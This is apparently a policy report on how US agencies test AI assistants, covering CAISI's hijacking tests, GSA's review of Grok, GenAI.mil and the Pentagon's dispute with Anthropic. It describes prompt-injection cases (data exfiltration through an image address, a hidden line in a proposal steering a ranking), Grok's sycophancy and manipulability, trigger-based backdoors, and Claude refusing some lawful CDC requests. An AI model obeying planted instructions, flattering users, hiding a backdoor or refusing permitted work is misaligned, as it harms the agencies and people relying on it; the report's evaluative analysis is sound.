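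Passing a hijacking test shows only that an assistant resisted the attacks testers tried, while any successful hijacking shows a real weakness. Private tests such as HijackEval make it harder for vendors to train a model to pass, but outsiders have to trust CAISI's account of what the test contains. Publishing the method but keeping the attacks secret, which is roughly what CAISI and Gray Swan do, seems a reasonable compromise.

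The tested model may also differ from the product an agency buys. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the US models' security with the safeguards that the general public gets. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without extra safeguards, and warned that the vendors' own services might give different results. A model's settings can also affect the results. Dziemian and colleagues found that 30% of their selected attacks worked on the Chinese model Kimi K2 when it reasoned before answering, and 35% when it did not.

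A finished assistant combines a model with permissions, filters and ways for data to leave. EchoLeak, for instance, sent data out through an image address in Copilot's answer. A test of the model alone could have shown that it followed the hostile email, but not that the data would get out. The added parts can also protect the user, such as by blocking an outgoing message from a hijacked model. An official can learn from a model's test results how often these outer defences will have to work, but those results can't replace a test of the whole product with the agency's own tools switched on.

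CAISI's method sets no pass mark for models or products. Its reports compare models, using phrases such as "probably more robust", but don't name an acceptable rate. A single pass mark would not suit every agency, but an authorizing official could set limits for a particular use. The benefits agency, for example, could switch off outgoing email if testers extracted even one claimant's file in a fixed number of attempts. The official would have to choose the limit before seeing the results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a product that staff already want.

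### Tests before release, and who sees the results

CAISI also tests some models before their developers release them. Under President Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the unit, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Later agreements covered tests of models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website without explanation. The agreements may still be in effect. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) still described CAISI as having a role in testing before deployment.

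President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that provides the framework for these tests. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Participation is voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

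As the order describes them, these tests measure how useful a model would be for cyberattacks, not how easily an outsider could hijack an agency's own assistant. A model too weak at hacking to fall under the framework could still follow instructions hidden in a line of text and forward a caseworker's files to an outsider.

Agencies may not see the results. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with AI developers and researchers, as Republican senator Budd (2026) noted in a letter to two White House officials. The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an earlier agreement, according to The Information's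 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

CAISI's publications have also become rarer. In June, administration officials told it to pause its public reports while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was not complete, since the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports date from July. In August, Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, asked the Commerce Department why it had blocked other reports. By November, ABC News said CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

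Keeping some of this work secret is reasonable, because attackers could learn from a detailed report which methods succeed. But Gray Swan's competition shows that testers can publish success rates while withholding most of the attacks. Budd, who supports the NSA's involvement, also asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

FedRAMP doesn't require a CAISI result for certification. A provider that has one could add it to its certification package, and an authorizing official can use any published evaluation as evidence. However, the legal presumption of adequacy applies to the security assessment in the package, not to a separate CAISI report. Officials also can't rely on a test they aren't allowed to see. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, a role that doesn't require it to advise agencies on what to buy. GSA has run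 its own safety tests on assistants it offers to agencies.

Agencies want this kind of evidence. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, quotes CAISI as saying that worries about the security of AI agents in government agencies "hinder adoption today". Test results for the models that agencies use could ease those worries or show that they are justified.

CAISI would need more stability to provide such a service. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next resigned in July, leaving NIST's director temporarily in charge. In October, Reuters reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political pressure could change or suppress the unit's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more influence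 and money. Independence matters especially for tests of US products, because the administration wants agencies to adopt these assistants quickly and would also oversee the people testing them.

A House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress could use such a law to require CAISI to share its hijacking test results, confidentially where necessary, with the officials who approve assistants, so that agencies could use tests the government has already paid for.

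## Grok: GSA's safety tests and the decision to deploy

GSA also tests AI models because it offers them to other agencies on a shared platform and through its purchasing contracts. Its testing of Grok is the clearest public case of an agency itself testing how a well-known assistant behaves. According to press reports, GSA found that Grok was too easy to manipulate. Agencies could still buy it for 42 cents, and the Defense Department put it on military networks.

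### How GSA tests a model

In August 2025, GSA opened USAi, a website where staff at any federal agency can try AI models before their agency buys one. GSA says the site is free to agencies and offers a chatbot, code generation and document summaries. It launched with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta but did not include Grok.

An unnamed official quoted in FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* said that each model goes through three evaluations before GSA lists it. The evaluations cover safety (for example, whether the model produces hate speech), how well it answers questions, and how it performs under red teaming. Agency administrators can view GSA's results on the platform.

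Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said on the record in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech* that GSA approves models in "families", so it evaluated Grok 3 and Grok 4 together. This saves work when vendors release new versions every few months, but related models can behave very differently, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor did in the reruns of Gray Swan's attacks.

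GSA tests each model without a system prompt, with an ordinary one, and with a "negative" one, which presumably pushes the model towards bad behaviour. Comparing the results shows how much a model's good behaviour depends on its system prompt. Agencies need to know this because they may write their own or use none.

Some of GSA's testing tools appear to be public. FedScoop found a user affiliated with GSA developing a testing program called ViolentUTF on the code-sharing site GitHub. The accompanying guide to red teaming covers harms such as toxicity and misinformation. The program gives outsiders some idea of how GSA tests models, but they would also need to know what score counts as a pass.

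Whitman said the testers would take their results on Grok to a "safety board", which would decide whether the models met its standards. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) contains GSA's formal rules. A board of senior executives sets how much AI risk GSA will accept and can order the shutdown of a high-impact AI system that breaks the rules. An AI Oversight Committee, with members from across GSA, reviews each proposed use. An earlier version of the plan, *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, described an "AI Safety Team" in almost the same words as the committee, so GSA may have renamed the team.

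The plan covers GSA's own use of AI. It doesn't give either body the power to stop another department from using a model it has bought through GSA.

### From the July outputs to the 42-cent agreement

GSA was dealing with xAI, Grok's developer, before these tests. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reports that they met on 4 June 2025 and that an xAI service agreement included the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". In July, two unnamed sources told FedScoop that Grok had been approved for inclusion in GSAi, the internal chatbot on which GSA later built USAi.

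That month, Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Its system prompt apparently included a new instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI apologised and blamed a change to its code. No attacker had broken in, so an assessment of logins and encryption would probably have found nothing wrong. A short instruction may have been enough to change Grok's behaviour, which shows why GSA tests models with different system prompts.

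xAI released Grok 4 in the same month without the usual system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) is dated 20 August. By then GSA was already evaluating the model, so its testers had to start without the developer's published results.

GSA left Grok out of both its August discount deals and USAi. Wired's sources believed GSA had dropped a planned agreement because of the antisemitic posts. But Musk had also clashed with President Trump, so safety may not have been the only reason. GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

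On 21 August, a leak exposed more than 370,000 Grok conversations through public search engines. Even so, GSA's leaders told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the agency's purchasing schedule, according to *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, Particle.news' summary of a Wired report based on an internal email. Grok 3 and Grok 4 then appeared in GSA's online catalogue.

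In September, GSA announced that any agency could use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027, with help from xAI's engineers. The agreement included an "upgrade path" to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP, which suggests the 42-cent version didn't meet FedRAMP's requirements.

An unnamed GSA official described the agency's tests in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The safety team had checked Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systemic bias, tried to reproduce the July outputs and looked for their cause, with help from data scientists in the chief data officer's office. That office then received the results and decided that Grok 4 was suitable for use within the safety team's guidelines.

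Whitman was both chief data officer and chief AI officer, so he oversaw part of the testing as well as the office that made the decision. The official didn't mention the safety board or explain the guidelines. The guidelines could have been strict, such as allowing Grok only with a particular system prompt, or could have allowed nearly any use.

Grok was still missing from USAi after the agreement because GSA was still testing its safety, according to Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*, which summarizes a Fast Company report. GSA was therefore offering every agency a model it had not yet cleared for its own platform.

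### The internal report

On 27 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials at several agencies had raised concerns about Grok, and described an internal GSA report. The New Republic's openly critical summary of the story, *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*, said the GSA report found that biased data or outside interference could influence Grok too easily. Futurism, also summarising the Journal, said GSA considered Grok too sycophantic. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants the government to stop using Grok, gave a similar account in *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* and added that officials thought the model might not fit government ethics standards.

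A sycophantic model tends to agree with its user. If a caseworker at a benefits agency wrote that a claimant was probably lying, the model might search for evidence of fraud and overlook an innocent explanation. This would be a problem even without an attacker, but an attacker may also find it easier to persuade such a model to ignore its restrictions.

The Journal also wrote that recent testing had shown Grok to be more vulnerable than other models to "data poisoning", the use of false or biased data to corrupt what a model relies on. It attributed this claim to unnamed people who had reviewed Grok for the government, according to a passage quoted by Senator Warren's office (2026). The claim is hard to interpret without knowing the test method. Data poisoning usually means tampering with a model's training data, which an agency can't easily test on a finished product. The testers may instead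 have given Grok misleading documents and checked whether its answers repeated the errors.

Either weakness would be a particular concern for Grok. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that xAI has trained Grok on data from X's users and promoted its live access to posts there. Anyone can post on X, so an attacker could try to plant false claims where Grok would find them. An agency could reduce this risk by using a version without live access to X, but that wouldn't undo any effect on training.

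Grok's weaknesses also depend on the safeguards a vendor or agency adds. The best public figures for Grok 4 without them come from the security company SplxAI, not GSA. CyberScoop reported that the base model followed hostile instructions in more than 99% of SplxAI's prompt injection attacks. Without extra instructions, Grok 4 scored 0.3% for security and 0.42% for safety, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 33% and 18%.

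xAI described a model with safeguards. Its card says that measures to make Grok 4 more politically objective also stopped it from being "overly sycophantic". This conflicts with GSA's reported finding only if GSA tested Grok with the same measures in place. Both could be right if the good behaviour disappears when an agency uses the model without them.

This could also explain how GSA approved Grok 4 in September and later described it as too easy to manipulate, since a model that is acceptable within strict guidelines can be unsafe outside them. The approval would then be useful only to agencies that received and followed the guidelines. If the safeguard was a system prompt, even those agencies would have had limited protection, because a hostile email could still override it. An official would need GSA's results for each set-up, including the attack success rates, to decide whether Grok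 was safe enough to read outside email.

According to The New Republic, the Journal reported that Ed Forst, GSA's administrator, raised the safety problems in a warning that reached the White House. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, then called a senior xAI executive. It is unclear what she asked xAI to do.

### The NSA's review and the Pentagon's decision

The National Security Agency (NSA) had reviewed Grok earlier, in 2024. According to the Journal, as quoted by Warren's office, the review found "particular security concerns that other models . . . didn't" have. The New Republic summarized the finding as the NSA considering Grok a bigger security risk than Claude. The review is classified, so outsiders can't check it. It also came before Grok 4, so it could not show whether the newer model had the same problems. Still, it gave the Defense Department, which includes the NSA,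 a reason to test Grok carefully before using it.

The department hired xAI in July 2025, the same month as Grok's antisemitic posts, under a contract worth up to $200 million. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received awards at the same time. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI assistants on unclassified networks. By late February, the department and xAI had also agreed on Grok's use in classified systems.

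The department's chief of responsible AI circulated memos about Grok's safety problems, according to the Journal passages quoted by Warren's office. That official later resigned, partly because safety had become "an afterthought" in the push to expand AI.

Two Democratic senators asked what testing the department had done. In February, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked whether the department had reviewed Grok's past incidents and compared the model with others before Hegseth's announcement. In March, Warren asked whether Grok had gone through the normal test and evaluation process for military purchases, and whether the department had required xAI to fix the problems that GSA and the NSA had found. The letters show that the senators could not tell from public information whether the department had done its tests, but they don't prove that it skipped them.

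In May, the Pentagon went ahead and put AI from xAI and six other companies onto its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon answered Reuters' questions about Grok. GSA gave its fullest public reply to doubts about Grok in an August 2025 statement to FedScoop, promising "rigorous safety protocols" and equal treatment for every company.

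A classified network would protect Grok from some attacks, because outsiders can't normally send email into the network and stolen data would have fewer ways out. But intelligence analysts often work with documents written by adversaries, which could contain hidden instructions or false information meant for an AI model. A hijacked or misled model could do far more harm on a classified network than at the benefits agency.

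According to The New Republic's summary, agencies were using Grok less and less, except to play the enemy in war games. Grok's tendency to follow instructions can be useful there because the model readily takes on a hostile role, and its mistakes are less dangerous in a game than in real intelligence work.

### FedRAMP status and actual use

xAI began seeking FedRAMP certification at the High level (now Class D) in spring 2026. The Department of Agriculture is its sponsor. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* says xAI must meet more than 400 security controls and pass an outside assessment, which could take a couple of years. In May, FedRAMP listed Grok for Government on the older Rev5 route with no agency authorizations. In an entry that appears to be Grok's, also with no authorizations, FedRAMP gives the status as "Agency Auth In Process"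 as of 10 April 2026.

If the process takes two years, it will run past June 2027, when FedRAMP stops granting new Rev5 certifications. xAI might then have to start again on the 20x route. Certification at either level would show that xAI protects government data well, but it would not settle GSA's concerns about sycophancy and manipulation, because FedRAMP doesn't require tests for them.

Agencies can use Grok without waiting for the certification, either with public information, which is outside FedRAMP's scope, or through another company's certified cloud. Microsoft's Azure offered Grok 3 in 2025, which let GSA study it.

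Few civilian agencies seem to have taken up the 42-cent offer. Reuters examined the government's inventory of AI uses for 2025 and found more than 400 that named a vendor:

| Technology | Uses in the 2025 inventory |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, including through Microsoft Copilot | 234 |
| Gemini and other Alphabet products | 33 |
| Claude | 26 |
| Grok and other xAI products | 3 |

The inventory understates use, since many entries don't name a vendor and the Pentagon isn't included. Grok was also available only in the last few months of 2025. Even so, the gap is very large. Reuters found limited tests at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management used Grok for simple tasks such as first drafts. Three technology staff at the Agriculture Department,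 Grok's sponsor, told Reuters they didn't know of anyone there using it.

In April 2026, xAI also lost a bid to build a Grok product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. The chatbot had not met the department's requirements, according to a person familiar with the matter.

Federal testers have since gained more ways to re-examine Grok. In March, GSA announced that CAISI, NIST's testing unit, would help it choose benchmarks, interpret results and test models in real federal work. In May, xAI signed an agreement with CAISI on pre-release testing (Burg, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*). New tests would be worthwhile even if GSA's report was entirely accurate, because xAI may have fixed some of the problems in later models.

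### Whether the tests worked

GSA's tests helped keep Grok off USAi, both at the launch and after the purchasing agreement. USAi was meant for every federal agency, so listing Grok there would have made it available to many employees who had no reason to suspect a problem. GSA left Grok off the platform even though the White House reportedly wanted it on sale. The testers also found weaknesses that a FedRAMP assessment might well have missed.

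Grok's low use elsewhere is harder to attribute to the tests. A Pentagon source told Reuters that engineers at the department's research agency generally avoided Grok because it was "just not the best model out there". Grok's public reputation and lack of a FedRAMP certification probably put off other agencies. Some officials may have heard about GSA's results, but Grok's use might have been low anyway.

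The tests had much less influence beyond USAi because different people decided where else the government could use Grok.

| Decision | Who makes it | Role of GSA's safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| List Grok on USAi | GSA | A model must go through them first |
| Sell Grok to agencies | GSA | GSA cited them, but was still testing Grok for USAi after the sale began |
| Certify Grok under FedRAMP | FedRAMP's director | Not required |
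| Use Grok at a civilian agency | The agency's authorizing official | Evidence, if the official receives the results |
| Use Grok on military networks | The Defense Department | Evidence, but GSA can't block the decision |

Separate decisions are reasonable. A model unsuitable for government-wide use may be fine for a small group drafting social media posts, and GSA doesn't know enough about military work to choose the Pentagon's tools. But the people who make these decisions need the test results. USAi shows administrators GSA's evaluations of the models on the platform. If GSA keeps a model off USAi because it did badly on the tests, administrators may never see the results that would help them most.

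Agencies may also have failed to carry out a duty to act. Branch, who works for Public Citizen, argues that White House guidance already requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it and stop using it if they can't reduce the risks. In the legal blog Notice & Comment, Branch also says the government must suspend Grok until a full safety review is complete. Branch's best example is the Livermore laboratory, which was using Grok to answer questions and draft documents while the Energy Department's inventory listed the testing and impact assessment as "in-progress".

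This argument depends on how each agency uses Grok. The strictest requirements apply to high-impact uses, and a pilot that drafts routine documents may not be one. For those uses, an official could read GSA's report, decide the risk was acceptable and sign. Branch's case is stronger for the Pentagon, where a wrong answer could affect military operations and two agencies had reportedly raised concerns beforehand.

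A model therefore had to pass GSA's tests to enter USAi, but for most other uses the tests were only advisory. GSA could make its advice more effective, without gaining any power over other agencies, by giving each buyer the test results with the purchase agreement. These would include how the model behaved without safeguards and which settings GSA considered safe. An authorizing official who still approved Grok would then do so knowing what the testers had found.

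## The Defense Department: GenAI.mil, crowdsourced testing and the exclusion of Claude

The Defense Department adds its own cloud approvals to FedRAMP's. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its whole workforce access to commercial AI assistants. Less than three months later it began removing Claude from its systems, although it had cleared the model for sensitive work. The removal followed a dispute over what the military could use Claude for, not a failed security test.

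### Impact levels

The department groups cloud services by impact level, which depends on how sensitive their data is. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, reviews a service and can grant it a provisional authorization at one of four levels (an earlier revision dropped levels 1 and 3). An office that wants to use the service still needs an ATO from its own authorizing official.

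| Level | Data | Main additions to FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity information | Few or none, since DISA generally accepts a FedRAMP Moderate result |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Extra defence controls, and connections through gateways that the department monitors |
| 5 | More sensitive CUI, and unclassified national security systems | Separation from customers outside the federal government |
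| 6 | Information classified up to Secret | Closed facilities on the department's secret network, with cleared staff |

The higher levels mainly affect where an assistant's model runs, who can reach the servers and how data enters and leaves. For example, a monitored gateway might have blocked the image URL that carried data out of Copilot in the EchoLeak attack.

The levels offer less protection against attacks that don't need to send data out of the network. Suppose a logistics officer asks an assistant to compare three contractors' proposals, and one contains a hidden line telling the model to rank it first. The officer uploads the file on purpose and no data leaves the network, but the recommendation is wrong. An assistant at level 5 could make this mistake as easily as one at level 2.

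### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened with one assistant, Google's Gemini for Government. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that an email invited staff to try it. In its launch release, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, said that certification for CUI and level 5 made every tool on the site "secure for operational use". Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) describes CUI as sensitive but unclassified information that needs specific safeguards.

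The same release promoted Gemini's connection to Google Search as a way to make answers more reliable. The connection probably reduces invented facts, but it also exposes the model to hostile web pages, as Perplexity's live search does.

On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, both accredited at level 5. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that work on a ChatGPT version for CUI had begun in February and that an OpenAI official had expected the version in early July. ChatGPT Mil lets staff upload files and build custom GPTs, which are saved assistants with their own instructions. Staff could use it for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). If colleagues share a custom GPT, a hostile document in its files could affect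 all of them.

The site has grown quickly. It had almost 1.7 million users at the start of July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. MeriTalk reported that the August announcement of Grok's launch gave a total of more than 1.7 million, out of the department's more than 3 million staff. By late September, more than 2 million people had used the site in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The new assistants may have attracted several hundred thousand people in a few weeks, or the August figure may have been out of date.

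Public assurances about the site concern its data protection. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that data stays in the government's environment and doesn't train the companies' models. The department doesn't appear to have published attack success rates for the three assistants or reported a security incident on the site.

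Staff can choose which assistant to use. A defence official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. That advice concerns quality, but models also differ in how easily a hostile document can hijack them, as Gray Swan's competition showed. An officer reading contractors' proposals has no published figures for judging which of the three assistants is safest for the job.

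### Crowdsourced testing in military medicine

The department had already tried one way to produce this kind of evidence, a red-teaming pilot in military medicine. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran the pilot with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three popular language models for summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot.

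The participants reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The office planned to turn them into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools, and to use them in shaping its generative AI policies. The datasets would be the most valuable result, because the department could use them to retest a model whenever the vendor changed it.

The total number of findings, about four per person, is hard to use. It isn't an attack success rate, because it doesn't show how often the models behaved well, and it combines security weaknesses with biased or mistaken answers. A hospital couldn't use it to choose between the three models.

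The pilot's strength was its choice of testers. A doctor would notice if a summary left out a patient's drug allergy, while a security specialist might not. Gray Swan's participants had a fixed goal in each scenario and a clear test of success, which made their results easier to count but less likely to reveal mistakes nobody had anticipated. The department needs both kinds of testing because it uses assistants for medicine, logistics and planning.

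The department has since cut back some of the offices that could do this work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. That office independently checks whether military systems work in realistic conditions. It deals mostly with major weapons programmes, so the direct effect on the testing of AI assistants may be small, but the department has fewer experienced testers. It has also lost the chief of responsible AI who warned about Grok.

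In January 2026, a strategy memo from Hegseth required every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". The requirement appeared in a passage on responsible AI titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Congress has asked for more testing in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the department to form a team to assess AI models and write a common framework for doing so.

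### Claude before the dispute

Hegseth's contract term led to the break with Anthropic. The most detailed public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, GSA and the department approved Claude for FedRAMP High and for impact levels 4 and 5. The approval probably applied to Claude running in other companies' certified clouds, since Anthropic had no FedRAMP certification of its own. A month later, the department hired Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI.

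Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited two military uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could select and attack targets without human involvement. The department had not described those terms as a security risk.

The case also includes a rare description of how the department tests models, from a statement by Anthropic's head of public sector that the government did not rebut. Before each new Claude model enters operational use, the department and the cloud provider test its security and evaluate it independently. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

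This is stricter than FedRAMP's rules for a change of model. But the public description doesn't mention hostile documents or attack success rates, so it is unclear how much of the testing is adversarial.

### How the department excluded Claude

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also believed existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

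OpenAI, by contrast, accepted "all lawful uses" when it announced ChatGPT's move to GenAI.mil in February. Its announcement, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), also described safeguards in the model and the platform.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept the same term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later noted that these threats were contradictory, since using the Act would imply that Claude was essential to national security.

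Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. A formal determination followed on 3 March, and two days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from all the department's systems within 180 days.

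Civilian agencies obeyed the president's order at once. GSA suspended Claude on USAi. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model, saying that its use was "strictly prohibited". The order had settled the matter, whereas in a normal ATO decision an official would have weighed Claude's security against the commission's needs.

### The government's case

The department set out its reasons in a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected to the company's terms, its public criticism of the department and its questions about Claude's use in a recent operation.

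The government didn't maintain all of these claims. It didn't rebut evidence that a Claude model stays the same after the department installs it, and that Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. The government then argued that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned". It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining objection was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

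The government has a better argument, which doesn't depend on sabotage. A military that plans around an assistant needs to know it will work when needed, and commanders can't be sure of that if the supplier can decide which lawful tasks are acceptable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised Judge Lin for giving too little weight to this "operational uncertainty". Thayer, who works for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business.

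As an example from the negotiations, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its prohibitions. An officer in the middle of an operation would hardly have time to wait for the company's answer, though Anthropic may have meant the proposal as a concession.

This concern fits the legal meaning of information security, which includes availability. A supplier that can withhold a service may threaten availability as much as a broken server does. Outside the military, a benefits agency would also want to know whether its vendor could prohibit a lawful use after staff had come to rely on the assistant.

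There was little evidence that Claude had failed in this way. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive asked a defence contractor about an operation. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

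### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. In the California case, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case continued, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. In the other case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

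Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two judges at the May hearing suggested AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust could justify the exclusion. Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026) reported that the third judge, Karen Henderson, called the department's actions "spectacular overreach". The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Henderson dissenting.

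| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on the department's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Can a supplier's restrictions count? | No, because the law covers hidden sabotage, not open disagreement over terms | Yes, because the restrictions could stop Claude from doing what the department needs |
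| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The 2010 law concerns an adversary who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The 2018 law covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation, which more easily describes a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

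Under such a broad reading, however, almost any AI vendor could qualify. All the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI described its own safeguards when it joined GenAI.mil. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary to define key terms, but that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

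Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would.

Until that changes, the department can keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work. The California ruling rejected the wider ban, so most civilian agencies can again decide whether to use Claude, subject to any appeal.

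### What a test could have measured

Judge Lin found nothing in the department's record to explain why its own tests before deployment would not reveal hidden biases or changes in behaviour. Tests could have answered some of the department's questions about Claude, but not all of them. Anthropic restricts Claude in three ways, and the government version differs from the commercial one:

| Restriction | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | Can a test measure its effect? |
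|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model refuses some requests | Models tailored to national security users | Yes, by counting refusals of legitimate tasks |
| Monitoring software | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene | Yes, in the installed system |
| Usage policy | Prohibits a list of uses | Prohibits fewer uses, but included the two in dispute | No, because it is a contract term |

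The department could have given Claude Gov, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok the same several hundred typical military tasks and counted how often each refused. If Claude Gov had refused far more often than the others, that would have been good evidence of an operational risk. The CDC incident can't replace such a test because it involved the commercial version of Claude.

Deliberate sabotage is much harder to rule out. A vendor could train a model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase or date, and testers who never tried that trigger would find nothing wrong. The department therefore had some reason not to rely on testing alone. But the same limit applies to every vendor on GenAI.mil, including those that accepted the department's terms, because agreeing to a contract doesn't make a hidden flaw easier to find.

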